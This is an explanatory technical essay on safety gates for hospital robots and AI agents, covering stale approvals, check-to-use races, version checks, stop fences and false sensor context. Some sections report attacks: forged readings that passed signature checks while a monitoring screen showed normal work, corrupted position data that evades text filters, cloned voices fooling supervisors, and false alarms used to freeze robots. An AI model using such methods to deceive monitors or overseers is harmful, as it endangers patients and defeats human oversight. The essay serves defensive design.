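A time limit can't detect a change that happens after a fresh reading. An operator might pause the line a millisecond after the planner checks it. In the tests, a gate that checked only the age of each request released every restart command that a pause had made wrong. The gate has to check the conditions again just before release, but someone can still pause the line between that check and the release. This interval was 1–2 ms on the main test network and about 4 ms on small embedded computers.

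XAIR can also run the last check and record its approval in one indivisible database operation. An auditor can then tell whether each change came before or after the approval. This does not shorten the interval before release, because the command still has to travel to the controller.

The gate can also miss a change that somebody undoes before the last check. If an operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes, every condition is true again, so a gate that checks only the current conditions will release the old restart command. This may be harmless, or the operator may have left a tool on the belt. A guard door that opens and closes while a command is waiting raises the same problem, since somebody may have walked in. The factory has to decide whether such an interruption should cancel waiting commands.

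A gate can detect the interruption if the record has a version number that goes up with every change. If the version is 41 at validation, the pause raises it to 42 and the resume raises it to 43, so the versions no longer match even though the line is running again. D'Agati and colleagues paused and resumed the line during 250 trials with each gate. The gates that checked only the conditions each released all 250 commands, and the gates that also compared versions released none. Open Policy Agent gave the same results as XAIR, with and without version numbers, so the protection came from comparing versions rather than from anything specific to XAIR.

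### A check inside the controller

In these tests, the gate checked a copy of the line's state. The controller holds the original, and each change takes time to reach the copy. To measure the effect of this delay, D'Agati and colleagues simulated a controller that read its inputs and carried out commands every 10 ms. They sent it restart commands and paused the line between 0 and 200 ms later. In other trials, they resumed the line shortly after the pause.

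| Final check | Commands that acted on a paused line (out of 1,100) | Commands carried out after a pause and resume (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate checks a copy of the state | 567 | 277 |
| Controller checks the conditions | 0 | 285 |
| Controller compares the version | 0 | 0 |

(With the copy, another 277 commands in the pause-and-resume trials acted while the line was still paused.)

The gate's copy of the line state is out of date when a pause has reached the controller but not yet the gate. The gate then reads "running" and releases the command, and the controller carries it out on a paused line. Having the controller check its own state prevents this, because it reads the state and starts the conveyor in the same 10 ms cycle. But this check can't detect that the line has stopped and restarted, which is why 285 commands got through. If the command also carries the version number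 that the gate read, the controller can compare it with its own and reject the command if they differ. All three methods let through every valid command in the control trials.

The total of 567 depends on when D'Agati and colleagues chose to pause the line, so it doesn't mean that half of all restart commands are dangerous. It also applies to a controller that obeys every command, whereas factory controllers routinely check their own state first. The timing of the dangerous period is more useful. On the main test network, the gate's check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 ms after the request. On a local wireless network, it missed at least half of those that came 20 to 40 ms after the request. Over a long-distance connection, it missed at least half from 160 ms up to 200 ms, the longest delay tested.

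The zeros also follow largely from the controller's design, as D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge. A controller that refuses any command with an old version number will never carry one out, so the test mainly confirmed that the number arrived correctly and that valid commands still worked.

That guarantee also requires that only the controller changes the state, and that it never reuses a version number while an old command might still carry it. The researchers' follow-up test on OpenPLC, open-source software for industrial controllers, didn't meet the second condition, because their program's counter went back to zero at every restart and ran out of numbers after about 327 s. This didn't affect the results, because no command waited that long and nobody restarted the controller. A factory would need a counter that keeps its value through restarts.

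All the controllers were software with no physical inputs or outputs. In the OpenPLC test, for example, the "effect" was a change to a stored number. D'Agati and colleagues haven't yet tried the system with a physical controller and real machinery.

### Nobody owns the corridor

A hospital could use this method for some of the conditions its delivery robot checks. The robot's own controller tracks whether somebody has paused the robot or locked its wheels, so it can check those facts in the same cycle that starts the motors. If the command also depends on a delivery order held in the hospital's computer, the controller has only a copy of that order, and the order may change before the copy is updated.

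The patient in the corridor is an even harder case, because no computer controls where the patient walks. The robot's record of the patient is always slightly out of date, wherever the check runs. D'Agati and colleagues don't claim to provide physical safety, and they leave collision limits and certified stops to the safety-rated layer.

A robot can at least use a recent reading. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a robot system that takes a new reading immediately before its base moves. Thea blocks the movement if no direction is clear. Otherwise, it shortens a straight movement to fit the available space.

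A robot can also allow for the remaining delay by keeping farther away from people. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) tested this in a simple simulation in which a child chases a robot around a grid. The safety software receives the child's position up to three steps late, and it keeps the robot farther from that position because the child may have moved since. In a real corridor, a child running at 3 m/s could be up to 1.5 m from the position given by a half-second-old reading. The separation distance used in factories similarly includes the distance a person can walk while the robot reacts.

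### The price of comparing versions

A version number can make a gate refuse commands for no good reason. If the number goes up whenever anything in the factory changes, a new temperature reading on another machine can cancel the conveyor's restart. D'Agati and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens when updates arrive at random:

*share of valid commands refused = 1 − exp(−λΔ)*

*λ* is the number of updates per second, and *Δ* is the time in seconds from when the gate first reads the version to when it makes the comparison. With 100 updates a second and a gap of 10 ms, one update arrives during the gap on average. The chance that none arrives is exp(−1), or about 37%, so the gate refuses about 63% of valid commands.

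On the main test network, the gate refused 64% of valid commands at 100 updates a second and 12% at 20 updates a second. The formula's match with the first figure is probably a coincidence, because with the same 10 ms gap it gives 18% at 20 updates a second. A gap of about 6 ms with evenly spaced updates fits both measurements better. The share refused is then the update rate times the gap, *λΔ*, which gives 60% and 12%.

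The spacing of updates greatly affects how many commands the gate refuses. If updates arrive exactly every 10 ms, every 10 ms gap contains one, so the gate refuses every command. One of the embedded computers in the tests had a typical gap of 9.9 ms and refused 95% of valid commands at 100 updates a second. A hospital that relied on the 63% figure could underestimate how many valid commands the gate will refuse.

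Making the version number cover less helps a great deal. It can count only changes to the values that the command's conditions mention, such as the state of the line and the gripper. More narrowly still, it can count only changes in whether a condition is true. D'Agati and colleagues compared all of these, first with 100 unrelated updates a second and then with a recording from a hydraulic test rig. The commands in the second test required the pressure to stay below a threshold, and it always did.

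| What raises the version number | Valid commands refused, unrelated updates | Valid commands refused, pressure recording |
|---|---|---|
| Any update | 64% | 37% |
| A change in a value the command uses | 0% | 37% |
| A condition becoming true or false | 0% | 0% |

Counting changes in the relevant values works well for values like the line's mode, which rarely changes. It fails for pressure, which changes slightly at almost every sensor reading. A robot's distance from the nearest person would have the same problem, because it changes constantly even when everyone is far away.

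Counting only changes in the conditions' truth avoids that problem but makes more work for the database, which has to re-evaluate every affected condition at each update. With 10 conditions, the database kept up with 100 updates a second. With 1,000 conditions it managed 53 updates a second, and with 10,000 it managed only 4.9, with a typical update taking about 0.2 s to apply. A better way of storing the conditions let it keep up with 1,000 conditions but not 10,000. A pause doesn't protect anyone until the database has recorded it, so a version meant to make the gate more accurate could leave it working from older information. D'Agati and colleagues measured this delay but not how many outdated commands got through because of it.

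Designers also need to choose carefully what a version number inside the controller covers. The researchers added three values to their simulated controller, each changing 20, 50 or 100 times a second. When one version number covered everything, 37%, 92% and 100% of valid commands failed to run, respectively. When it covered only the state of the line, the controller refused none of 800 commands.

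*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in office software. It compared a fingerprint of the whole system's state with a fingerprint of only the facts that mattered to each decision. In one set of cases, both detected all 15 outdated approvals, but the whole-state fingerprint also cancelled one approval unnecessarily. In a second set, the whole-state fingerprint made five unnecessary cancellations and the narrower one made none. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so the counts show how the method behaves but don't measure how often the problem would occur at work.

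### When the producer forgets a condition

XAIR checks only the conditions that a producer includes in a request. If the planner omits the condition that the line must be in run mode, the gate does not check the line's mode. When D'Agati and colleagues left this condition out as a test, the gate released the restart command after every pause.

The operator can prevent this by making some conditions mandatory for each type of action. XAIR then adds "the line is in run mode" to every restart request, and the producer can't remove it. In the tests, this condition blocked every restart after a pause. In the hospital, a similar rule might require working brakes for every "drive" request, whatever conditions the planner includes.

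Mandatory conditions are reliable only if the people and programs that can edit them are trustworthy, so XAIR can restrict changes to requests carrying an operator's token. But D'Agati and colleagues assume that producers may make mistakes but aren't malicious, and their prototype doesn't authenticate producers or the programs that update the record of the plant. They say a real installation would have to authenticate both.

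### A restart that arrives after a stop

XAIR lets a stop request through without checking its age or any conditions, because a gate that fails closed could otherwise block the stop. But if an earlier restart request is still waiting in the gate when somebody asks for a stop, the conveyor halts and then the gate releases the restart.

D'Agati and colleagues deliberately created this situation. They delayed the last check on a restart by 40 ms and sent a stop for the same machine up to 60 ms after the restart. In 238 of 330 trials, the gate released the restart after the stop. Recording the approval in one indivisible database step didn't help, as the gate still did this in 245 of 330 trials.

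Their solution is a "fence". When a stop comes in, the gate writes down the time. Every other request for that machine then has to meet one more condition:

*time of the latest stop ≤ time of this request's decision*

If the planner decides on a restart at 10:00:00 and a nurse stops the machine a second later, the gate blocks the restart. A restart decided on at 10:00:05 can go ahead if it meets the other conditions. With the fence on, the gate released none of the 330 restarts after the stop, though the true release rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The gate also released all 100 valid commands in each control test, so it wasn't blocking everything.

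The fence can't cancel a command that has already passed its last check. It also covers only one machine, so stopping the delivery robot wouldn't cancel a waiting command to the lift doors in front of it. The operator must also classify actions correctly, because a restart wrongly labelled as a stop would skip every check. Emergency stops don't use XAIR because they belong to the safety-rated layer.

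Chepuri and Srivastava warn about a related mistake in AuthGuard-R. If the gate crashes, the controller must not fall back on the planner's original command.

### Estimating how long an approval lasts

A fixed freshness window treats every situation alike. An approval to drive might stay valid for several seconds when everyone is 10 m away, but for only a fraction of a second when somebody is just outside the minimum distance. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, propose a method called the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates how long each approval will last:

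*steps left = distance from the limit / recent change per step*

One of the simulators models a wireless network that must keep packet loss (the share of messages that go missing) at or below 10%. If the loss is 4% and has been changing by about 1 percentage point per step, it could reach the limit in 6 steps. In that case, the shield refuses an approved change that would take 8 steps to reach the network and uses a fallback action.

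Shraga and colleagues tested the shield in five software simulators, including ones for the wireless network and a system that assigns computing jobs. With a delay of eight steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals had become wrong by the time the system used them, and the shield reduced this to 0% to 1.8%.

A gate could achieve a similar reduction by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers also measured how well the wireless network performed. Its average score was −960 with or without the shield, but fell to −1,200 with a fixed age limit. This is a good result for the shield, though it comes from one simulator with one length of delay.

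The shield isn't a safety guarantee, because it assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. People are a difficult case for this assumption. Suppose a robot must keep at least 1 m from a patient who has been standing still 2 m away, and the patient starts walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes a reading every 0.1 s. After one reading, the patient is 1.84 m away and will reach the limit in about 0.5 s. The shield would estimate about 5 s, because it averages recent changes and gives the newest one a weight of only 10%. The estimate would be shorter if the shield's designer had capped it at a lower value.

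For people, it is safer to divide the remaining distance by the fastest speed the designer expects. At 1.6 m/s, the remaining 0.84 m allows 0.5 s, regardless of what the patient was doing a moment earlier. Shraga and colleagues say more generally that a known upper limit on the rate of change would be enough to keep the measured value within bounds. The drawback is that the robot treats everyone standing still as if they were about to walk toward it at full speed.

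The choice of fallback also matters, because doing nothing may be fine for a wireless network but wrong for a robot that is halfway through a door.

The researchers designed the shield for gates that rely on language models, but their experiments with it used a simple program to approve actions. They tested four language models separately on the wireless network, without the shield. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals were wrong eight steps later. Some of those were wrong from the start, so the figures don't show how many approvals became wrong during the delay.

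### The same race in software agents

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use", and security researchers were studying it in file systems by the 1990s. For example, a program checks that it may open a file with a certain name, and an attacker swaps in a different file before the program opens it. AI agents are more exposed because they often process an observation for seconds before acting on it.

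In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks for AI agents, such as managing a calendar or a bank account. In 56 of them, a change between two steps could have made the agent act on outdated information. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into one tool shortened the gap between them from 1.7 s to 0.07 s.

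Web pages can also change before an agent acts. An agent may try to click "Continue reading" but hit an advertisement that loaded after it read the page. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten web-browsing agents and found that all of them sometimes acted on outdated pages. They then gave one agent a program that watched for changes and cancelled the click if the page had changed. The agent had failed in all 14 test cases, but with this program it failed in none, even when the researchers ran each case ten times. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages might change made no difference.

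Both studies suggest that robot designers should put the last check in ordinary code instead of telling the planner to be careful. Neither study's method completely removes the delay between check and action. Jiang and colleagues' agent still had about 0.13 s between the check and the click, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 0.2 m in that time.

Delays also cause trouble when several agents share a resource. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to spend one more. Each request is within the limit when the gate checks it, so both go through and the team spends 11. The same problem could occur when two delivery robots use a lift that has room for one. If both check while the lift is empty, both get permission to enter.

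If the gate handled one request at a time across the whole hospital, a robot in the pharmacy would have to wait for one in the laundry. Peng and Wu's system instead protects only the information each decision depends on. In the hospital, the gate would reserve the lift when it gave the first robot permission, so the second robot would have to wait.

Other designs tie an approval to the facts behind it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify an optional fingerprint of the relevant data, which the gateway recalculates before acting. The software in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) lets each approval be used only once and cancels it if the facts change. For example, if a manager approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the old approval no longer permits the payment.

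An approval can remain in force after the situation it was based on has changed, so checking that nobody has withdrawn it isn't enough. In a demonstration in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent got approval to change a file but had to wait, and another agent updated the file in the meantime. The first agent's approval was still in force, so the software let that agent overwrite the newer contents.

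Most of these designs run the check in the agent or in a gateway, using whatever information that component has. D'Agati and colleagues point out that this information is only a copy of the actual state. They report 567 restarts on a paused line, which show what can happen when the copy is a few milliseconds out of date.

### How often the world changes in time

A few milliseconds will rarely matter for a fact that changes once a day. D'Agati and colleagues used the production log of a workshop to estimate how often a decision about an idle machine would be out of date after different delays:

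| When somebody makes the decision | After 1 minute | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment while the machine is idle | 0.13% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| As soon as the machine becomes idle | 14% | 35% | 43% |

The rows differ so much because of long idle periods, such as nights and weekends. A random moment is likely to fall in one of these periods, when nothing is about to change. A planner that responds as soon as a machine is free makes decisions at the busiest time. Hospital robots would probably be closer to the second row, since people send them on errands when the wards are active.

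The log comes from one workshop and records nothing shorter than a minute, so it can't show how often a pause falls within the last few milliseconds before a command. D'Agati and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for actions that could do serious harm or that wait a long time for approval. A medicine delivery that waits 20 minutes for a pharmacist's signature is one example. The gate should check the order, the destination and the robot again after the pharmacist signs, because all three may have changed during the wait.

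## What happens when the context is false

A fresh reading can still be wrong. The delivery robot's camera may miss a patient because of accidental error, such as sunlight reflecting off the floor, or deception, where somebody has interfered with the camera. The gate often can't distinguish between the two. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, their survey of robot safety, that a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can produce the same failure in a laser scanner.

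The difference between accidental errors and deliberate interference matters when engineers estimate the risk. If a camera and a scanner each miss 1% of people, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person about once in 10,000 encounters. That figure doesn't apply when someone interferes with both sensors at once and waits until a patient is in the way.

Accidental errors are probably a bigger problem for hospitals than attacks at present. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid robot security and knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. But they point out that these robots work in places where anyone can walk up to them.

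### Which way the gate goes wrong

A false value can make the gate too permissive or too strict:

| False value | What the gate does | Possible honest cause | Who could cause it deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor empty | Allows 1.0 m/s towards a patient | A linen cart hides the patient | Someone near the robot, or malicious software on it |
| Person ahead | Slows or stops for nobody | A reflection in a glass door | Someone near the robot, or malicious software on it |
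| Brakes at full strength | Keeps too short a distance | A faulty brake sensor | Someone who services the robot, or malicious software on it |
| Motor overheating | Refuses the errand | A loose wire | Someone who services the robot, or malicious software on it |
| Caller is a nurse | Accepts an unauthorised order | The staff register still lists a former nurse | Someone with a stolen key or login |
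| Caller unknown | Refuses a real nurse | An expired certificate | Someone who can edit the staff register |

Errors that make the gate too permissive are harder to notice than errors that make it too strict. If a robot refuses a real nurse, someone complains within minutes. In the separation example, a robot with half-strength brakes needed to stay 1.72 m from an approaching person. If the gate's record wrongly shows healthy brakes, the robot stays only 1.09 m away, and nobody finds out until it has to stop quickly.

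False context can also mislead the people who supervise the robot. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that a cloned voice can impersonate an operator and that convincing fake evidence can persuade a human to approve an unsafe action. Escalating a doubtful request to a supervisor therefore helps less if the supervisor sees only footage that supposedly came from the robot's camera.

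*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false instructions from false facts. An attacker who wants the medicine at Station 103 could try to change the order, but a signed mission prevents this. If the attacker instead corrupts the robot's position estimate, the robot may take the medicine to the wrong station while following the genuine order. A filter that looks for malicious text would miss this attack because it contains no forbidden instruction.

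Researchers have studied some of these problems much more than others. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. Half of the attack records involve cameras and other sensors, but only four directly involve the robot's stored information about its own state and surroundings. Among the defences, 46 protect the point where a decision becomes an action, eight protect that stored information, and two protect the robot's internal messages and network. These counts reflect research interest, not danger. A gate is a defence at the point of action, and Liu and colleagues warn that such a defence may not detect that the information it relies on is false.

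### Why a valid signature isn't enough

SROS 2 can protect a message in transit between programs, but it can't show that the message was true when it was sent.

Shen, Geng and colleagues demonstrated this gap on a real robot arm in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026). Malicious software on the robot's side replaced the readings before SROS 2 protected them, so the false readings arrived with valid credentials. The arm made unauthorised movements while the monitoring screen showed it doing its normal task. The attack worked in all 100 trials with SROS 2 on and all 100 without it.

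SROS 2 worked as designed, because it protects messages only once they enter the communication system. The experiment gave the attacker two large advantages. The malicious software was already running alongside the robot's own programs, and anyone monitoring the arm had no independent view of it. A fixed camera might have exposed the deception immediately.

Messages between robots have the same limitation. If one delivery robot tells another that the corridor is clear, a signature can prove which robot sent the message, but not that the message is true, because the sender's camera may be dirty.

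### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who then landed in the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes how a car's software misjudged a collision. After a collision, the software chose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic, based on details such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classed this collision as a side impact and told the car to pull over.

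In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing from reports that Cruise commissioned. The car was stationary for only about a twentieth of a second. It then dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, reaching 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

The commissioned technical report found no hardware or software failure. The software had lost track of the pedestrian shortly before the impact, even though her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because it had recent evidence that somebody had probably been hit.

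A second mistake made the outcome less severe. One wheel was turning at a different speed from the others because it was on the pedestrian's leg. The software misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car, according to a passage of the report in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars*. Stopping was the right response, even though the health reading was false. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 30 m.

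The collision software, like a context-dependent gate, used a reading of the scene to decide whether the car could move. But it also chose the movement, whereas a gate checks requests from a planner. The accident is strong evidence that a system that misreads the scene can allow a dangerous movement instead of requiring a stop. It doesn't show how often that happens. NHTSA was also investigating a separate problem, whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road.

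### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. An earlier repair had left one of the plane's angle sensors miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) found that a single failed angle sensor had set off the dangerous nose-down movements on both flights.

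The false reading did so much damage partly because MCAS could act repeatedly. When a pilot countered MCAS with an electric switch and then released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the tail surface by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Several commands could move it too far for the pilots to compensate with their main pitch control.

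Indonesian investigators listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

Boeing changed MCAS so that it now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control of the plane. The last two changes would reduce the harm even if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

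MCAS is less like a robot gate than the Cruise software is, because it started movements of its own, which a gate that only allows, limits or refuses requests can't do. But some gates, such as Contextual Safety Filtering, also replace a dangerous movement with a different one. Suppose a gate moves the delivery robot 10 cm away from any obstacle it detects. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting an obstacle, 30 corrections would move the robot 3 m, perhaps to the top of a staircase. The gate needs a limit on the total correction as well as on each step.

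### Independent sensors

A gate with two sensors can detect when they disagree, but not which one is wrong. On the 737 MAX, a disagreement now switches MCAS off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A delivery robot can't safely keep operating with its detection of people switched off, so its gate should use the more cautious reading.

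This reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms. Suppose a camera and a scanner each miss 5% of people and each raise a false alarm on 2% of empty corridors. If their errors are independent, the two possible rules perform as follows:

| Rule | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down if either sensor detects someone | 0.25% | About 4% |
| Slow down only if both do | About 9.8% | 0.04% |

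Near patients, the clearly better rule is to treat a person as present if either sensor detects one. Under this rule, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a person, but can make the robot react to a person who isn't there by fooling only one.

Two sensors may share a weakness. A linen cart can hide a patient from both, and malicious software on the computer that processes their data can alter both sets of readings. Surve and colleagues found that researchers usually test sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time, so there is little evidence on how well these defences work when somebody interferes with several sensors at once.

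### Checks against physics

A plausibility check rejects readings that can't be true. If the nearest person is 1.5 m away in one reading and 6 m away a tenth of a second later, they would have to have moved at 45 m/s. The gate should keep treating them as nearby until it has good evidence that they have left. This rule might have helped in the Cruise collision, where the software lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away.

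These checks work best on sudden errors. A sensor that is wrong by a constant amount, like the miscalibrated one on the Lion Air aircraft, can pass any test of how quickly its readings change.

Carefully forged readings are even harder to detect. Shen and colleagues tried four checks on their false arm data, including limits on each value and a test of whether the reported speed matched the change in position. They ran the attack 100 times against each check. The best check detected 13% of the attacks, and the others detected 5%, 2% and none. Even if no two checks caught the same attacks, all four together would catch only 20%. A hospital would also need to know how often the checks wrongly rejected genuine readings, which Shen and colleagues don't report.

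The poor result comes from one arm doing one task, and the forged data described the arm's own joints. Data about a corridor might be easier or harder to check. Forging the data would also have been harder if the check had compared the arm's readings with a source the attacker didn't control, such as a separate camera.

Some tests for fake data are too slow to gate actions in real time. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective switch in a power grid that works on a 4 ms cycle, while one method of authenticating recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That method could still help verify an operator's recorded command. Hatami and colleagues conclude that a detector's result shouldn't be the deciding factor in a system where mistakes can injure people. A robot could reasonably use a detector to block suspicious requests, but a result of "probably genuine" shouldn't be used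 to permit an action that would otherwise be blocked.

### Signing at the sensor, and limits on each source

Shen and colleagues recommend that a protected chip in the sensor sign each reading as soon as the sensor takes it. The chip would also add a number that increases with each reading, so that nobody could submit an old reading as a new one. Software elsewhere on the robot could then no longer forge readings without detection. The researchers don't test this remedy.

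Signing a reading earlier still doesn't make it true. A camera with a covered lens would sign a black image, and the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft would have signed the wrong angle.

Limits on each source, like AuthGuard-R's rules about who may fill in which field, reduce what a false value can affect. Under these rules, a false scanner reading may delay the medicine but can't redirect it. Liu and colleagues want every piece of information to carry its source, its age and the actions it may influence. A source can still enter a false value in a field it is allowed to fill.

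### Unverified context may only tighten

None of these defences can guarantee that the context is true, so the gate also needs a rule for context it can't trust. The restriction suggested for AI models, that they may tighten limits but never loosen them, works for any unverified context. For speed, this tighten-only principle looks like this:

*permitted speed = the lowest of the outer limit and the caps set by unverified context*

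The worst a false reading can do is leave the speed at the outer limit.

Suppose the hospital sets the outer limit at 0.3 m/s and a camera reading falsely indicates an empty corridor. The robot may still hit a patient, but at no more than 0.3 m/s. At that speed, a 100 kg robot carries 4.5 joules, compared with 50 joules at 1.0 m/s. The collision could still knock over a frail patient, so the outer limit is useful only if it is low enough to be tolerable when every reading that indicates safety is false.

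The gate can still use context to avoid harm, but even a true report of an empty corridor can't raise the speed. Each trip down the corridor therefore takes 140 seconds longer than at 1.0 m/s, which adds up to about 38 hours over 980 harmless trips a month.

If the hospital sets the outer limit at 1.0 m/s to recover that time, a false "corridor empty" reading allows the robot to move towards a patient at 1.0 m/s. The principle guarantees only that the gate allows nothing that a fixed rule with the same limit would have refused. A hospital that chose a higher limit because it trusted the camera could end up worse off than with a lower fixed limit.

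A better compromise is to let a well-verified input raise the limit. A safety-rated laser scanner could allow 1.0 m/s when nobody is near, while the ordinary camera could only reduce the speed:

| Design | Speed in an empty corridor | Speed towards a patient the camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outer limit 0.3 m/s, camera may only lower it | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Outer limit 1.0 m/s, camera may only lower it | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
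| Scanner may raise 0.3 to 1.0 m/s, camera may only lower it | 1.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s or less, unless the scanner misses the patient too |

The third design is the best of these if the hospital can afford the scanner and the scanner can detect the hazard. It can't detect a wet floor, for example, so the robot would still depend on the camera for that. Even a verified sensor can fail, so the hospital has to decide how low a failure rate it needs before a sensor may raise the limit.

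The principle applies a little differently to health and identity. A low battery reading can shorten a trip, but a high one shouldn't extend it beyond a fixed maximum length. Caller identity is useful only if it can grant permission, which is a good reason to require a signature. An unverified caller can ask the robot to stop but shouldn't be able to make it open the medicine drawer.

Designers also have to be careful about what counts as tightening. Cruise's software pulled the car over to try to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that this term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk. Pulling over was a new movement, so under the tighten-only principle an unverified "side impact" could not have authorised it. The car would have stayed where it was until somebody checked. The drawback is that many cars would then block traffic after minor bumps, and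 the city had already complained about Cruise's cars obstructing roads and emergency crews.

### When false alarms stop the robot

If a gate lets any unverified input restrict the robot, a single false input can stop it. If ten inputs each raise a false alarm on 1% of trips, and the alarms are independent, about 9.6% of trips will have at least one false alarm, which would interrupt about 94 of the 980 harmless trips in a month.

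Somebody could also cause the alarms deliberately. Security engineers call an attack that makes a system unavailable "denial of service", and Liu and colleagues describe research in which false inputs make a robot freeze or keep refusing to act. The attacker doesn't have to get past the gate, because a strict gate blocks the robot's actions in response to the false inputs. Delaying one medicine run may be a nuisance, but stopping every robot in the hospital during an emergency could be dangerous.

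The hospital can limit the damage by choosing what each input can make the robot do. The ordinary camera might be able to slow the robot to 0.3 m/s, while only the scanner and the emergency stop could halt it. A false camera alarm in the corridor would then delay the robot by up to 140 seconds instead of stranding it. The drawback is that the camera could no longer stop the robot for a hazard that only the camera can detect, such as a spill.

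When a sensor has raised several false alarms, it is safer for a member of staff to inspect the corridor and the sensor before restoring normal speed than for the gate to ignore the sensor. Ignoring it would loosen a restriction on weak evidence, and somebody could trigger false alarms on purpose to get a working sensor ignored.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Cruise recalled its software again in 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, increasing the risk of a crash (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). Hospital robots have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a robot detects a person who isn't there while a porter is pushing a bed close behind it, slowing down gradually is usually safer than stopping suddenly.
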